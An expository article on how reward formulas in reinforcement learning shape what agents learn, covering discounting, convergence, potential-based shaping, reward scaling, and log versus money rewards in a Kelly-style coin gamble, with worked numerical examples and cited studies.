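# How the Choice of Reward Formula Shapes What Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Do

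## Rewards, returns and what it means for an agent to converge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it for board games, robot control, trading and, more recently, training language models to solve mathematical and programming problems. In supervised learning, the more common method, people supply the right answer for every training example. A reinforcement learning agent instead receives a number after it acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that actions leading to high numbers become more frequent.

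Some details of a reward formula change which behaviour is best, while others affect only how quickly or reliably the agent learns. Many look like matters of taste, such as whether to use dollars or percentages, whether to include a small penalty for risk, and whether rewards are around 1 or around 1,000. Telling the two kinds apart requires a few terms.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

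At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, picks an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to a new state. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the probability of each next state and reward depends only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering earlier states and actions. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s.

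An agent trades an artificial share that falls by 1 dollar every Monday and rises by 3 dollars every Tuesday. On Monday morning the agent is in the state "cash" and can buy one share or wait. Waiting ends the week with a reward of 0. Buying brings a reward of −1 by Monday evening and puts the agent in the state "holding". On Tuesday morning it can keep the share, for a reward of 3, or sell it immediately, for a reward of 0. Either choice ends the week. Each week is one *episode*, and every episode starts in cash. The agent starts with no information about these rules.

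What the agent has to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given step onward. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ below 1, the sum stays finite even when a task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Discounting also determines how much a later gain can make up for an earlier loss, which matters a good deal in the share example.

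| Behaviour | Dollars at the end of the week | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, then keep | 2 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy, then sell | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With the same rewards, buying and keeping has the highest return at γ = 0.9, but waiting has the highest return at γ = 0.3. The best choice changes at γ = 1/3, where −1 + 3γ is zero.

Because both the policy and the environment can be random, we compare policies by their expected return. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tosses a fair coin at both decisions has V(holding) = 1.5, Q(cash, buy) = −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35 and V(cash) = 0.175. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return.

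### Two ways of learning

*Q-learning* keeps an estimate of Q for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves one estimate part of the way towards a better-informed figure:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and α, the step size, sets how far the estimate moves. The bracket is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, minus the old estimate. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and the agent buys and then sells in its first week. Its estimate for buying drops to −0.5. The estimate for waiting is still 0, so a *greedy* agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, will wait in every later week and never learn about Tuesdays.

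The usual remedy is *epsilon-greedy exploration*, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it buys about once every twenty weeks. Suppose it keeps the share each time. The estimate for buying is −0.75 after the second purchase, −0.20 after the third and 0.41 after the fourth, which makes buying the greedy choice. Those three exploratory purchases take about sixty weeks, during which the greedy policy earns 0. In large problems a neural network replaces the table of estimates, as in the deep Q-network (DQN), familiar from Atari video games.

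*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and J(θ) is its expected return from the start of an episode. The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest, and the algorithm estimates it from sampled episodes:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

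The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The bracket before it sets how far to move in that direction, or reverses it if negative. The term b(s) is a *baseline*, any number that does not depend on the action. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged and typically reduces the variance of the gradient estimate (*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The baseline's contributions to the expected gradient cancel because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 for any θ.

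Tuesday's decision alone shows the effect. Let h be the probability of keeping the share, currently 0.5, and suppose the algorithm adjusts h directly. The factor ∇ log π is then 2 for keeping and −2 for selling. Without a baseline, the estimated gradient is 3 × 2 = 6 when the agent keeps the share and 0 when it sells, an average of 3. With a baseline of 1.5, the estimate is 1.5 × 2 = 3 for keeping and (−1.5) × (−2) = 3 for selling, so the average is the same but the noise is gone. In real problems, with random rewards and many steps, some noise remains.

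That baseline of 1.5 was V(holding), and V(s) is a common choice of baseline. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action does than the policy's average from the same state. For the coin-tossing agent, the advantage of buying is 0.35 − 0.175 = 0.175. Because V is not known exactly during training, many algorithms learn an estimate of it, called the *critic*, alongside the policy. Actor–critic methods also use the critic to estimate rewards that have not yet arrived, scoring an action by r + γV(s′) − V(s). The *Pre-Strings Lectures* note that this reduces the variance, but an inaccurate critic biases the gradient. For example, a critic that still values both states at 0 scores buying at −1, so the update makes buying less likely even though its true advantage is positive.

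### Optimal policy, converged policy and evaluation measure

The optimal policy follows from the reward formula, the discount factor and the environment, and it exists whether or not anyone trains an agent. The *converged policy* is the one training settles on, which also depends on the step size, the exploration, the network and luck. The *evaluation measure* is what people use to judge the trained agent, such as money earned over a year or the fraction of problems solved.

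In the share example, an agent can converge to a policy that isn't optimal, or to an optimal policy that doesn't earn the most money. At γ = 0.9 the optimal policy is to buy and keep, but the greedy Q-learner without exploration settled on waiting. At γ = 0.3 waiting is optimal, so an algorithm that learns to wait has converged correctly, but the owner makes $0 by the end of the week when $2 was available. Neither agent ever trades, but more exploration fixes only the first, and a higher discount factor fixes only the second.

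The first agent has a sound reward but fails to learn, while the second has a misspecified reward, one that ranks policies differently than its designer would. The question for every choice in a reward formula is therefore whether it changes the optimal policy, where and how fast training settles, or both. Another question is how a designer can tell which of these has happened when an agent's return ends up near zero or below.

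Scores collected during training can also mislead, because they usually include exploratory actions. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that has learned the share example perfectly still averages 1.49 a week, against 1.7 for its greedy policy. In a textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. Q-learning finds the optimal path, which runs along the edge, but its random moves repeatedly send it over during training. It therefore collects less reward during training than Sarsa, a method that takes its own random moves into account and learns a longer detour. Anyone choosing between the two methods by their training scores would pick Sarsa and get the worse path.

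### What "converged" can mean

When practitioners say an agent has converged, they often mean that its learning curve, the average return plotted against training time, has flattened. They may also mean that the policy has stopped changing, or that it has reached a *local optimum*, where no small change to the parameters raises the expected return, though a very different policy might do far better.

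When Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, they provably converge to the optimal values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). Policy gradient methods with shrinking steps have a weaker guarantee of reaching a local optimum. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) notes that there are no global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case, which leaves out neural networks, and warns that the algorithms can settle on suboptimal policies without any diagnostic sign.

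A flat curve does not even show that the policy has stopped changing. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the greedy action changes while DQN-style agents learn Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed it in about 10% of states. Late in training, when the score had stopped moving, the figure was still about 5% per update, even in Pong, where the play was arguably optimal. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median guess was 1,000.

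The churn arises partly because a network shares its weights across states, so an update computed on a small batch also changes the outputs for states outside it. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses this effect. When Schaul and colleagues replaced the deep network with a linear function, the churn fell sharply. It also fell under an algorithm that widens the gap between the estimates for the best and second-best actions. Many of the switches may therefore be between actions with nearly equal estimates, which would help explain how the policy can keep changing while the score stays the same.

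A flat learning curve does not prove that an agent has reached a local optimum. *Ray Interference* (2019) analyses a small model with two component tasks, each scored between 0 and 1. The only stable point is full success at both tasks. Mastering one task but not the other puts the agent at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some direction still leads upward. Near a saddle point, the learning curve flattens, sometimes for a long time, before learning speeds up again.

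In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with four billion parameters on a family of programming puzzles that it could not solve in 128 attempts. The reward was 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training on this reward from the start failed because the algorithm learns from differences between the rewards of several attempts at the same puzzle, and all the attempts scored 0. In another run, the researchers first gave partial credit for each test passed, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model fully solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. At step 400 the two runs would have looked much the same, even though the model in the second run was already learning from rare successes that the first run lacked.

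Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory of such plateaus for a one-layer transformer that must chain many simple operations and is rewarded only for the final answer. When the chain exceeds a critical length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. If the training problems increase smoothly in difficulty, progress on easier problems makes the next ones learnable, and performance improves steadily. Large gaps in difficulty lead to long plateaus and sudden jumps instead. The proofs cover only this simplified model, but experiments on multi-digit multiplication show the same pattern.

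The share example can produce both kinds of flat line. Let p be the probability of buying and h the probability of keeping, and let gradient ascent adjust the two numbers directly. At γ = 0.9 the expected return is

$$J = p\,(2.7h - 1)$$

Two agents each buy with probability p = 0.01. The first then keeps the share with probability h = 0.2, and the second with probability h = 0.6. Their expected returns J are −0.005 and +0.006, so both curves look like zero on an ordinary plot. For the first agent, the slope of J in p is 2.7 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.46, so training drives p down to 0. The slope in h is 2.7p, which is 0 at that point, so the agent stays at this local optimum. For the second agent, the slope in p is +0.62, and training raises its return to the maximum of 1.7. Most neural-network policies compute probabilities in a way that never quite reaches 0, so the first agent would be on a very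 long plateau rather than permanently stuck. A designer with a limited training budget may not notice the difference between the two.

The design choices come in a fairly natural order. A designer first picks the unit in which to count a gain: money, a percentage, a logarithm or gain per unit of risk. The designer then adds a penalty for risk, with its weight, and any costs for acting. Once the formula is complete, the designer sets the scale of the rewards and decides whether to normalise them, which means rescaling them during training by statistics of the data. Finally, the designer checks the result and, if it is poor, finds out whether the reward or the learning caused the problem. All of these steps are easier for someone who knows which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged.

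## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged

If a change to a reward preserves the ranking of policies by expected return, the optimal policy stays the same. The change can then affect only how the agent learns.

A weaker requirement is that the best policy stays best, even if the order of the other policies changes. That is enough for an algorithm that always finds the optimum, but many algorithms aren't guaranteed to find it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) therefore suggest that preserving the whole order may be prudent. Suppose the designer of the share example adds a penalty of 2 for selling on Tuesday. At γ = 0.9, buying and keeping is still optimal, with a return of 1.7, because that policy never sells. But for an agent that still tosses a coin on Tuesdays, the value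 of owning the share falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Buying is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.55 instead of 0.35, while waiting is still worth 0, so the penalty pushes an agent early in training away from the optimal policy.

### Multiplying every reward by a positive constant

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant k preserves the whole ranking. The return is a discounted sum, so the common factor comes out:

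$$G'_t = k\,r_{t+1} + \gamma\,k\,r_{t+2} + \dots = k\,G_t, \qquad J'(\pi) = k\,J(\pi)$$

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant k leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies every policy's expected return by k and so keeps their ranking the same. Counting the share example in cents, for instance, turns returns of 1.7, 0 and −1 into 170, 0 and −100. A negative k would reverse the ranking.

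The proof assumes an agent that maximises only expected return. Many algorithms add a bonus for keeping the policy random, and this bonus does not grow with the rewards. Neural networks can also learn differently when the rewards are larger.

The factor must also apply to every reward, because doubling the weight of a single penalty changes the trade-off between that penalty and everything else. People can also mistake clipping for scaling. Clipping replaces rewards above 1 with 1 and rewards below −1 with −1. In the share example, it reduces Tuesday's reward from 3 to 1, so buying and keeping returns −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 and waiting becomes optimal. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues warn in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) that clipping does not preserve the original problem and can make optimal performance impossible.

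### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward in an episode of T steps raises the return by

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

or by cT without discounting. If every episode has the same length, all policies gain the same amount and the ranking stands. The same is true of a task that never ends, where every return rises by c/(1 − γ). The trouble starts when the agent's actions affect T.

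In the share example, waiting ends the episode after one step and buying ends it after two. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, waiting returns −2 and buying and keeping returns −3 + 0.9 × 1 = −2.1, so waiting becomes optimal. The designer could prevent this by making the episode continue through Tuesday for an agent that waits, with a reward of 0 for that step before the subtraction. Waiting would then return −2 − 0.9 × 2 = −3.8, which is 1.7 less than buying and keeping, the same difference as before the subtraction.

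Adding a penalty for each step can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent in a maze receives −1 per step to encourage it to hurry. A goal worth +10 is 50 steps away, and a pit that ends the episode is 3 steps away. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns −50 + 10 = −40 and falling into the pit returns −3, so an agent that learns perfectly goes to the pit.

With a penalty of p per step, reaching the goal returns 10 − 50p and falling into the pit returns −3p, so the goal is better only if p is below 10/47, or about 0.21. If p stays at 1, the goal must be worth more than 47, or the pit must carry its own penalty of more than 37. These thresholds depend on the distances to the goal and the pit, so a reward that works in a small maze can fail in a larger one.

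A bonus of +1 for each step survived causes the opposite problem. Reaching the goal now returns 50 + 10 = 60, but wandering until a time limit of 1,000 steps returns 1,000, so the agent avoids both the pit and the goal. Such a bonus makes sense when survival is the task, as in balancing a pole.

Both failures occur in practice. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. One method, GAIL, rewards the agent using a learned score for how closely its behaviour resembles the expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares several formulas for that score. Agents with always-positive rewards failed in every environment tested, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task with several possible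 endings, agents with always-negative rewards had shorter episodes but succeeded less often than agents with a neutral reward, because they ended episodes without completing the task.

This bias can also make a learning method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to expose it. In both tasks, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A method with a built-in tendency to end episodes early scores well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

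Early termination is common in simulated movement tasks, where it usually speeds up training. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows that combining it with negative rewards can create a local optimum at which the agent ends the episode as soon as possible. The paper's remedies are a penalty for termination or an "alive bonus" for all other states. The size of either has to be calculated, as in the maze example, because too large a bonus creates the opposite problem.

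### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to add more informative hints than a constant, such as a bonus for progress. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example of the problem. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gives +2 and a step back gives −1. Any loop with as many steps forward as back has a positive total reward, so without discounting, enough loops give more reward than reaching the goal.

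The paper that Klassen presents, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), describes a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state that expresses roughly how promising it is, and adds to each reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

On the bicycle's road, the potential could be 0, 3, 6 and 9 at successive points. With γ = 1, a step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3, so going in a loop once again reduces the total reward.

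The proof adds up the bonuses over an episode that runs from state s₀ to state s_T:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. If the other remaining term is zero, shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, which preserves their full ranking. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975.

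The cancellation requires the designer to use the agent's own discount factor in F. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the final term, γ^T Φ(s_T), vanishes in a task that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task with episodes, the term depends on the state where the agent finishes, and therefore on the agent's actions.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, even though its original reward is 0. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, fixes this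 problem. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in another episode that passes through it.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that if Φ equals c/(γ − 1) in every state, then γΦ − Φ equals c. But the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, so the last reward has to change by c/(1 − γ) instead of c. This is the discounted sum of the constants the agent would have received from that step on if the episode had gone on forever. For the share example with c = −2 and γ = 0.9, this means subtracting 2 from Monday's reward for buying and 20 from any reward that ends the week. Waiting then returns −20, and buying and keeping returns −3 + 0.9 × (3 − 20) = −18.3. Both returns are 20 lower than before, so their ranking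 is unchanged.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other added bonus may change the optimal policy in some environment. Such a bonus can be harmless in a particular task, but the designer needs to know something about that task to be sure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, in a known environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's expected reward. For example, a designer can replace a 50% chance of a reward of 10 with a guaranteed reward of 5. This last change is safe only while the odds stay the same. If the real chance is 90%, the original reward averages 9, while the replacement remains 5. An agent trained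 in a simulator with slightly wrong odds can therefore learn a different policy than the designer intended.

Bonuses that weren't designed as differences of a potential can also be converted into that form. Many agents receive a bonus for exploring unfamiliar or unpredictable situations, which can lead them to keep watching a screen of flashing random images. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) convert such bonuses by correcting only the end of the episode, since they observe that any stream of bonuses already has the required form at every step except the last. In two small grid environments, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

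### Same optimum, different learning speed

An agent can learn much faster from one reward than from another that ranks policies the same way. The greedy Q-learner in the share example got stuck on waiting because buying cost 1 before it brought any gain. Suppose the designer gives the state "holding" a potential of 2 and "cash" a potential of 0. Buying now earns −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, keeping earns 3 − 2 = 1 and selling earns −2. The returns of the three behaviours are still 1.7, 0 and −1. But after the same unlucky first week, in which the agent buys and then sells, its estimate is 0.4 for buying and −1 for selling. In the second week it buys again and keeps the share, without taking any random actions.

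Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measured how much learning differs between rewards that share the same optimal policy. They generated about 10 million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a lava square, and about 5,000 of these made the intended policy optimal. They then ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each of those. The number of steps at which the agent preferred the intended action varied widely between them.

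One explanation is the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. When the gap is small, a small error in the value estimates can rank the wrong action first. Sowerby and colleagues compared three rewards on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, where the agent starts at the left end and the goal is at the right end.

| Reward | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|
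| +1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step, 0 at the goal | 0.0485 |
| −1 per step, +1 at the goal | 0.0509 |

The gap is smallest at the left end, where the goal is 59 steps away and a wrong move wastes one step. Under the goal reward, arriving is worth 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485, and a one-step delay reduces that value by 5%, or 0.0024. Under the step penalty, the delay adds one more −1 at the end of the walk, which is −0.0485 after discounting. The gap under the combined reward is the sum of these two gaps. In the experiment, agents learned much faster from the step penalty and the combined reward than from the goal reward.

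The gap can't be the whole explanation, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 20 multiplies the gap by 20 but doesn't make the task easier for a learner that stores its estimates in a table. Sowerby and colleagues avoid the most obvious form of this problem by keeping all rewards between −1 and 1. On the chain, however, the return under the step penalty is always 20 times the return under the goal reward, minus 20. The two rewards therefore rank all policies identically, and their gaps differ twentyfold only because of scale.

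The remaining difference is the shift of −20, which matters because the estimates start at 0. Under the step penalty, 0 is too optimistic, so every action the agent tries turns out worse than it expected, and it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. Under the goal reward, all the estimates stay at 0 until the agent reaches the goal by chance. Koenig and Simmons argued in 1993 that, with estimates starting at zero, the time to learn from a goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a step penalty, the number of steps needed grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

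Wiewiora proved a general version of this connection in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A Q-learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that has Φ(s) added to its initial estimates. On the chain, a learner with the goal reward and initial estimates of 1 would therefore choose the same actions as one with the step penalty and initial estimates of 0.

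Even an ideal potential can fail if the initial estimates don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal value of each state as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, so every optimal action earned 0 and every other action earned less. With initial estimates of 0, the agent quickly learned good routes. With initial estimates of 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. When the estimates start at 1, the agent has to try every action, possibly several times, before the best one stands out. When they start at −1, the first action it tries can look better than the untried ones, so it keeps repeating that action.

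Müller and Kudenko suggest shifting the potential by a constant in all non-terminal states. This works like changing the initial estimates, which are hard to set directly in a neural network. But because the potential must still be zero at the end of each episode, the last step carries a large correction. Early in training, this correction can draw the agent towards any ending or keep it away from the goal.

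Constants can also slow learning in tasks that never end, even though they don't change the ranking of policies. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of three states with an average reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.8, the values of the states are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the differences between values matter for choosing actions, and these have barely changed, but the learner must now estimate them on top of a common level of about 100. In control experiments, adding a constant to the rewards made standard methods perform much worse but didn't affect methods that subtract a running average of the rewards. *Return-based Scaling* points out that in tasks with episodes, a constant offset also forces the learner to estimate how much time is left.

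Rewarding intermediate steps doesn't always speed up learning either. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state of the chain. When every subgoal had a reward of −0.7 and ordinary states had −1, agents learned more slowly than with no subgoals. When the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal, agents learned much faster. The researchers relate this to the *subjective discount*, the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is still optimal. In the share example it is 1/3. A low subjective discount means the agent can find the right action without looking far ahead, and it was a fairly reliable sign of fast learning. It was 0.82 with the rising subgoal rewards and 0.95 with the equal ones.

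Some designers deliberately use rewards that can change the best policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that shaping which leaves returns unchanged gives the agent no lasting incentive to explore. To speed up learning, it proposes a reward that may have a different optimal policy, and uses it within a larger procedure that still converges to an optimal policy for the original reward.

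| Change to the reward | Does it preserve the optimum? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by k | Yes | k is positive and the agent maximises only expected return |
| Change the weight of one term | Not in general | Depends on the task |
| Clip large rewards | Not in general | Safe if no reward exceeds the limits |
| Add a constant c to every reward | Yes | All episodes have the same length, or the task never ends (γ < 1) |
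| Add a constant c when the agent can end the episode | Not in general | Safe if the last reward changes by c/(1 − γ) instead (γ < 1) |
| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Yes | γ is the agent's own discount factor, and Φ is bounded and zero wherever an episode stops |
| Add a bonus for progress with no matching penalty for going back | Not in general | Depends on the task |
| Move reward between the outcomes of an action | Yes | The action's expected reward stays the same, and so do the odds |

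## Choosing the unit of gain: money, percentage, logarithm or gain per unit of risk

A designer who wants an agent to grow a $100 account has to decide how to measure each change in it. The reward could be the change in dollars, the change divided by the initial $100, the change divided by the balance just before the step, or the change in the logarithm of wealth. All four are positive when the account grows and negative when it shrinks, but they can add up to different totals over several steps. The table shows these totals when the account rises from $100 to $150 and then falls to $90.

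| Reward | First step | Second step | Sum | What the sum measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in money | +50 | −60 | −10 | Total profit |
| Change divided by initial wealth | +0.50 | −0.60 | −0.10 | Total profit as a share of initial wealth |
| Change divided by current wealth | +0.50 | −0.40 | +0.10 | Profit per dollar if every step started from the same balance |
| Change in log wealth | +0.405 | −0.511 | −0.105 | Logarithm of final wealth divided by initial wealth |

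Dividing each reward by the initial balance only changes the units if every episode starts with the same balance. With a starting balance of 100, it multiplies every reward by 1/100, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If starting balances vary, so does the factor. The best action in each state is still the same, but a network that has to trade off accuracy between large and small accounts will give the small ones more weight than it would with rewards in money.

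Dividing each gain or loss by current wealth changes the objective. Suppose an agent with $100 must either stay out of an asset or hold it while it rises 50% and then falls 40%. Holding loses $10, but its percentage rewards add up to +0.10, so holding becomes the optimal policy. The sum is positive because it doesn't reflect that the fall applies to $150 and the rise to only $100. This sum would be the right measure for an owner who withdraws profits and refills the account after losses.

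Log rewards avoid this problem, because the intermediate terms cancel and only initial and final wealth remain. When outcomes are certain, log and money rewards rank policies the same way. When outcomes are random, the rankings can differ, because the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. For a small proportional gain x,

$$\ln(1+x) \approx x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

so a log reward is roughly the percentage reward minus half its square, and large swings in either direction cost something. Losing everything gives a reward of minus infinity, so a designer who uses logarithms also has to set a floor.

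The cancellation assumes that γ is 1. With discounting, the return from holding the asset is 50 − 60γ dollars, which is positive whenever γ is below 5/6. At γ = 0.8, the plain money reward therefore makes a losing trade optimal.

### A gamble with a good average and a bad typical outcome

An agent can stake any fraction F of its wealth on a fair coin flip. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40%. If the agent stakes everything, each round multiplies its wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round.

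One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the mean factor is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, but the median factor, which comes from 50 wins and 50 losses, is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The agent needs at least 56 wins to finish ahead, which happens in about 14% of runs. More than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 71 wins, which make up about one run in 62,000.

The expected log reward per round measures how typical wealth grows:

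$$g(F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+0.5F) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-0.4F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 0.1F - 0.2F^2)$$

The expression in the last bracket is largest where its slope, 0.1 − 0.4F, is zero, which gives F = 0.25. This is an instance of the Kelly criterion, named after J. L. Kelly, who wrote a 1956 paper on sizing repeated bets.

| Stake | Log growth per round | Median factor after 100 rounds | Mean factor after 100 rounds |
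|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.0062 | 1.86 | 3.46 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 11.8 |
| 100% | −0.053 | 0.005 | 131 |

The optimal policy under the money reward is to stake everything. The percentage reward leads to the same policy, because its expected value per round is 0.05F at any level of wealth. An agent that learns this policy will nearly always lose almost all its money in a long game, even though neither formula looks wrong.

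### What agents learn from the gamble

A process is *ergodic* if the average over many parallel runs at one moment equals the average over one very long run. The rewards in this gamble are non-ergodic because a few runs with enormous gains dominate the average over runs, and a single agent almost never has such a run.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained agents on the gamble with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. Each agent started with 100 and chose its stake before every round. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers ran each learned policy 100 times, for 1,000 rounds each time.

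| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in money | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

Over 100 runs, the agent trained on money had the lowest mean and median, although its objective was expected money. This is because 100 runs are too few to include the rare winning runs. When the researchers ran the same policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010, higher than the log-trained agent's mean over 100 runs.

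None of these agents found the optimal policy for its reward. Staking everything for 1,000 rounds would give a median of about 10⁻²¹, so the money-trained agent had learned to stake less than the full amount. A constant stake of 25% would give a median of about 49,800, almost nine times what the log-trained agent achieved. Some log-trained agents also got stuck at a stake of zero, which is a failure of learning because log growth rises as the stake increases from zero. But the signal is weak. At the best stake, the log reward averages 0.006 a round, and its standard deviation is 0.11, about eighteen times as large.

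The learned transformation in the last row of the table is meant for problems where nobody knows in advance that the logarithm is suitable. The algorithm watches one run and estimates v(u), the typical squared change in wealth when wealth is u. It then builds

$$h(x) = \int^x \frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}$$

and rewards the agent for changes in h. Where changes in wealth are large, h is flatter, so its own changes have about the same spread at every level. In the coin gamble, changes are proportional to wealth, so v(u) is proportional to u², the integrand is proportional to 1/u, and h is a logarithm up to a constant factor.

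The choice of transformation matters. When Baumann and colleagues tried an exponential one, which is common in research on risk-averse agents, the agents consistently learned to stake nothing. They also tested the learned transformation on two standard control tasks, changing the equipment's dimensions after training. It helped slightly with balancing a pole and a great deal with reaching with a robot arm. Each comparison is based on five runs.

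Permanent failures can also make rewards non-ergodic. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always goes direct will almost surely be wrecked eventually. Ordinary expected return is enough to favor the safe route here if it accounts for the deliveries a wrecked robot never makes. Without discounting, the safe route has the higher expected total over any working life longer than about 1,900 steps. In the coin gamble, by contrast, a longer horizon makes the problem worse, because the mean and the median move further apart.

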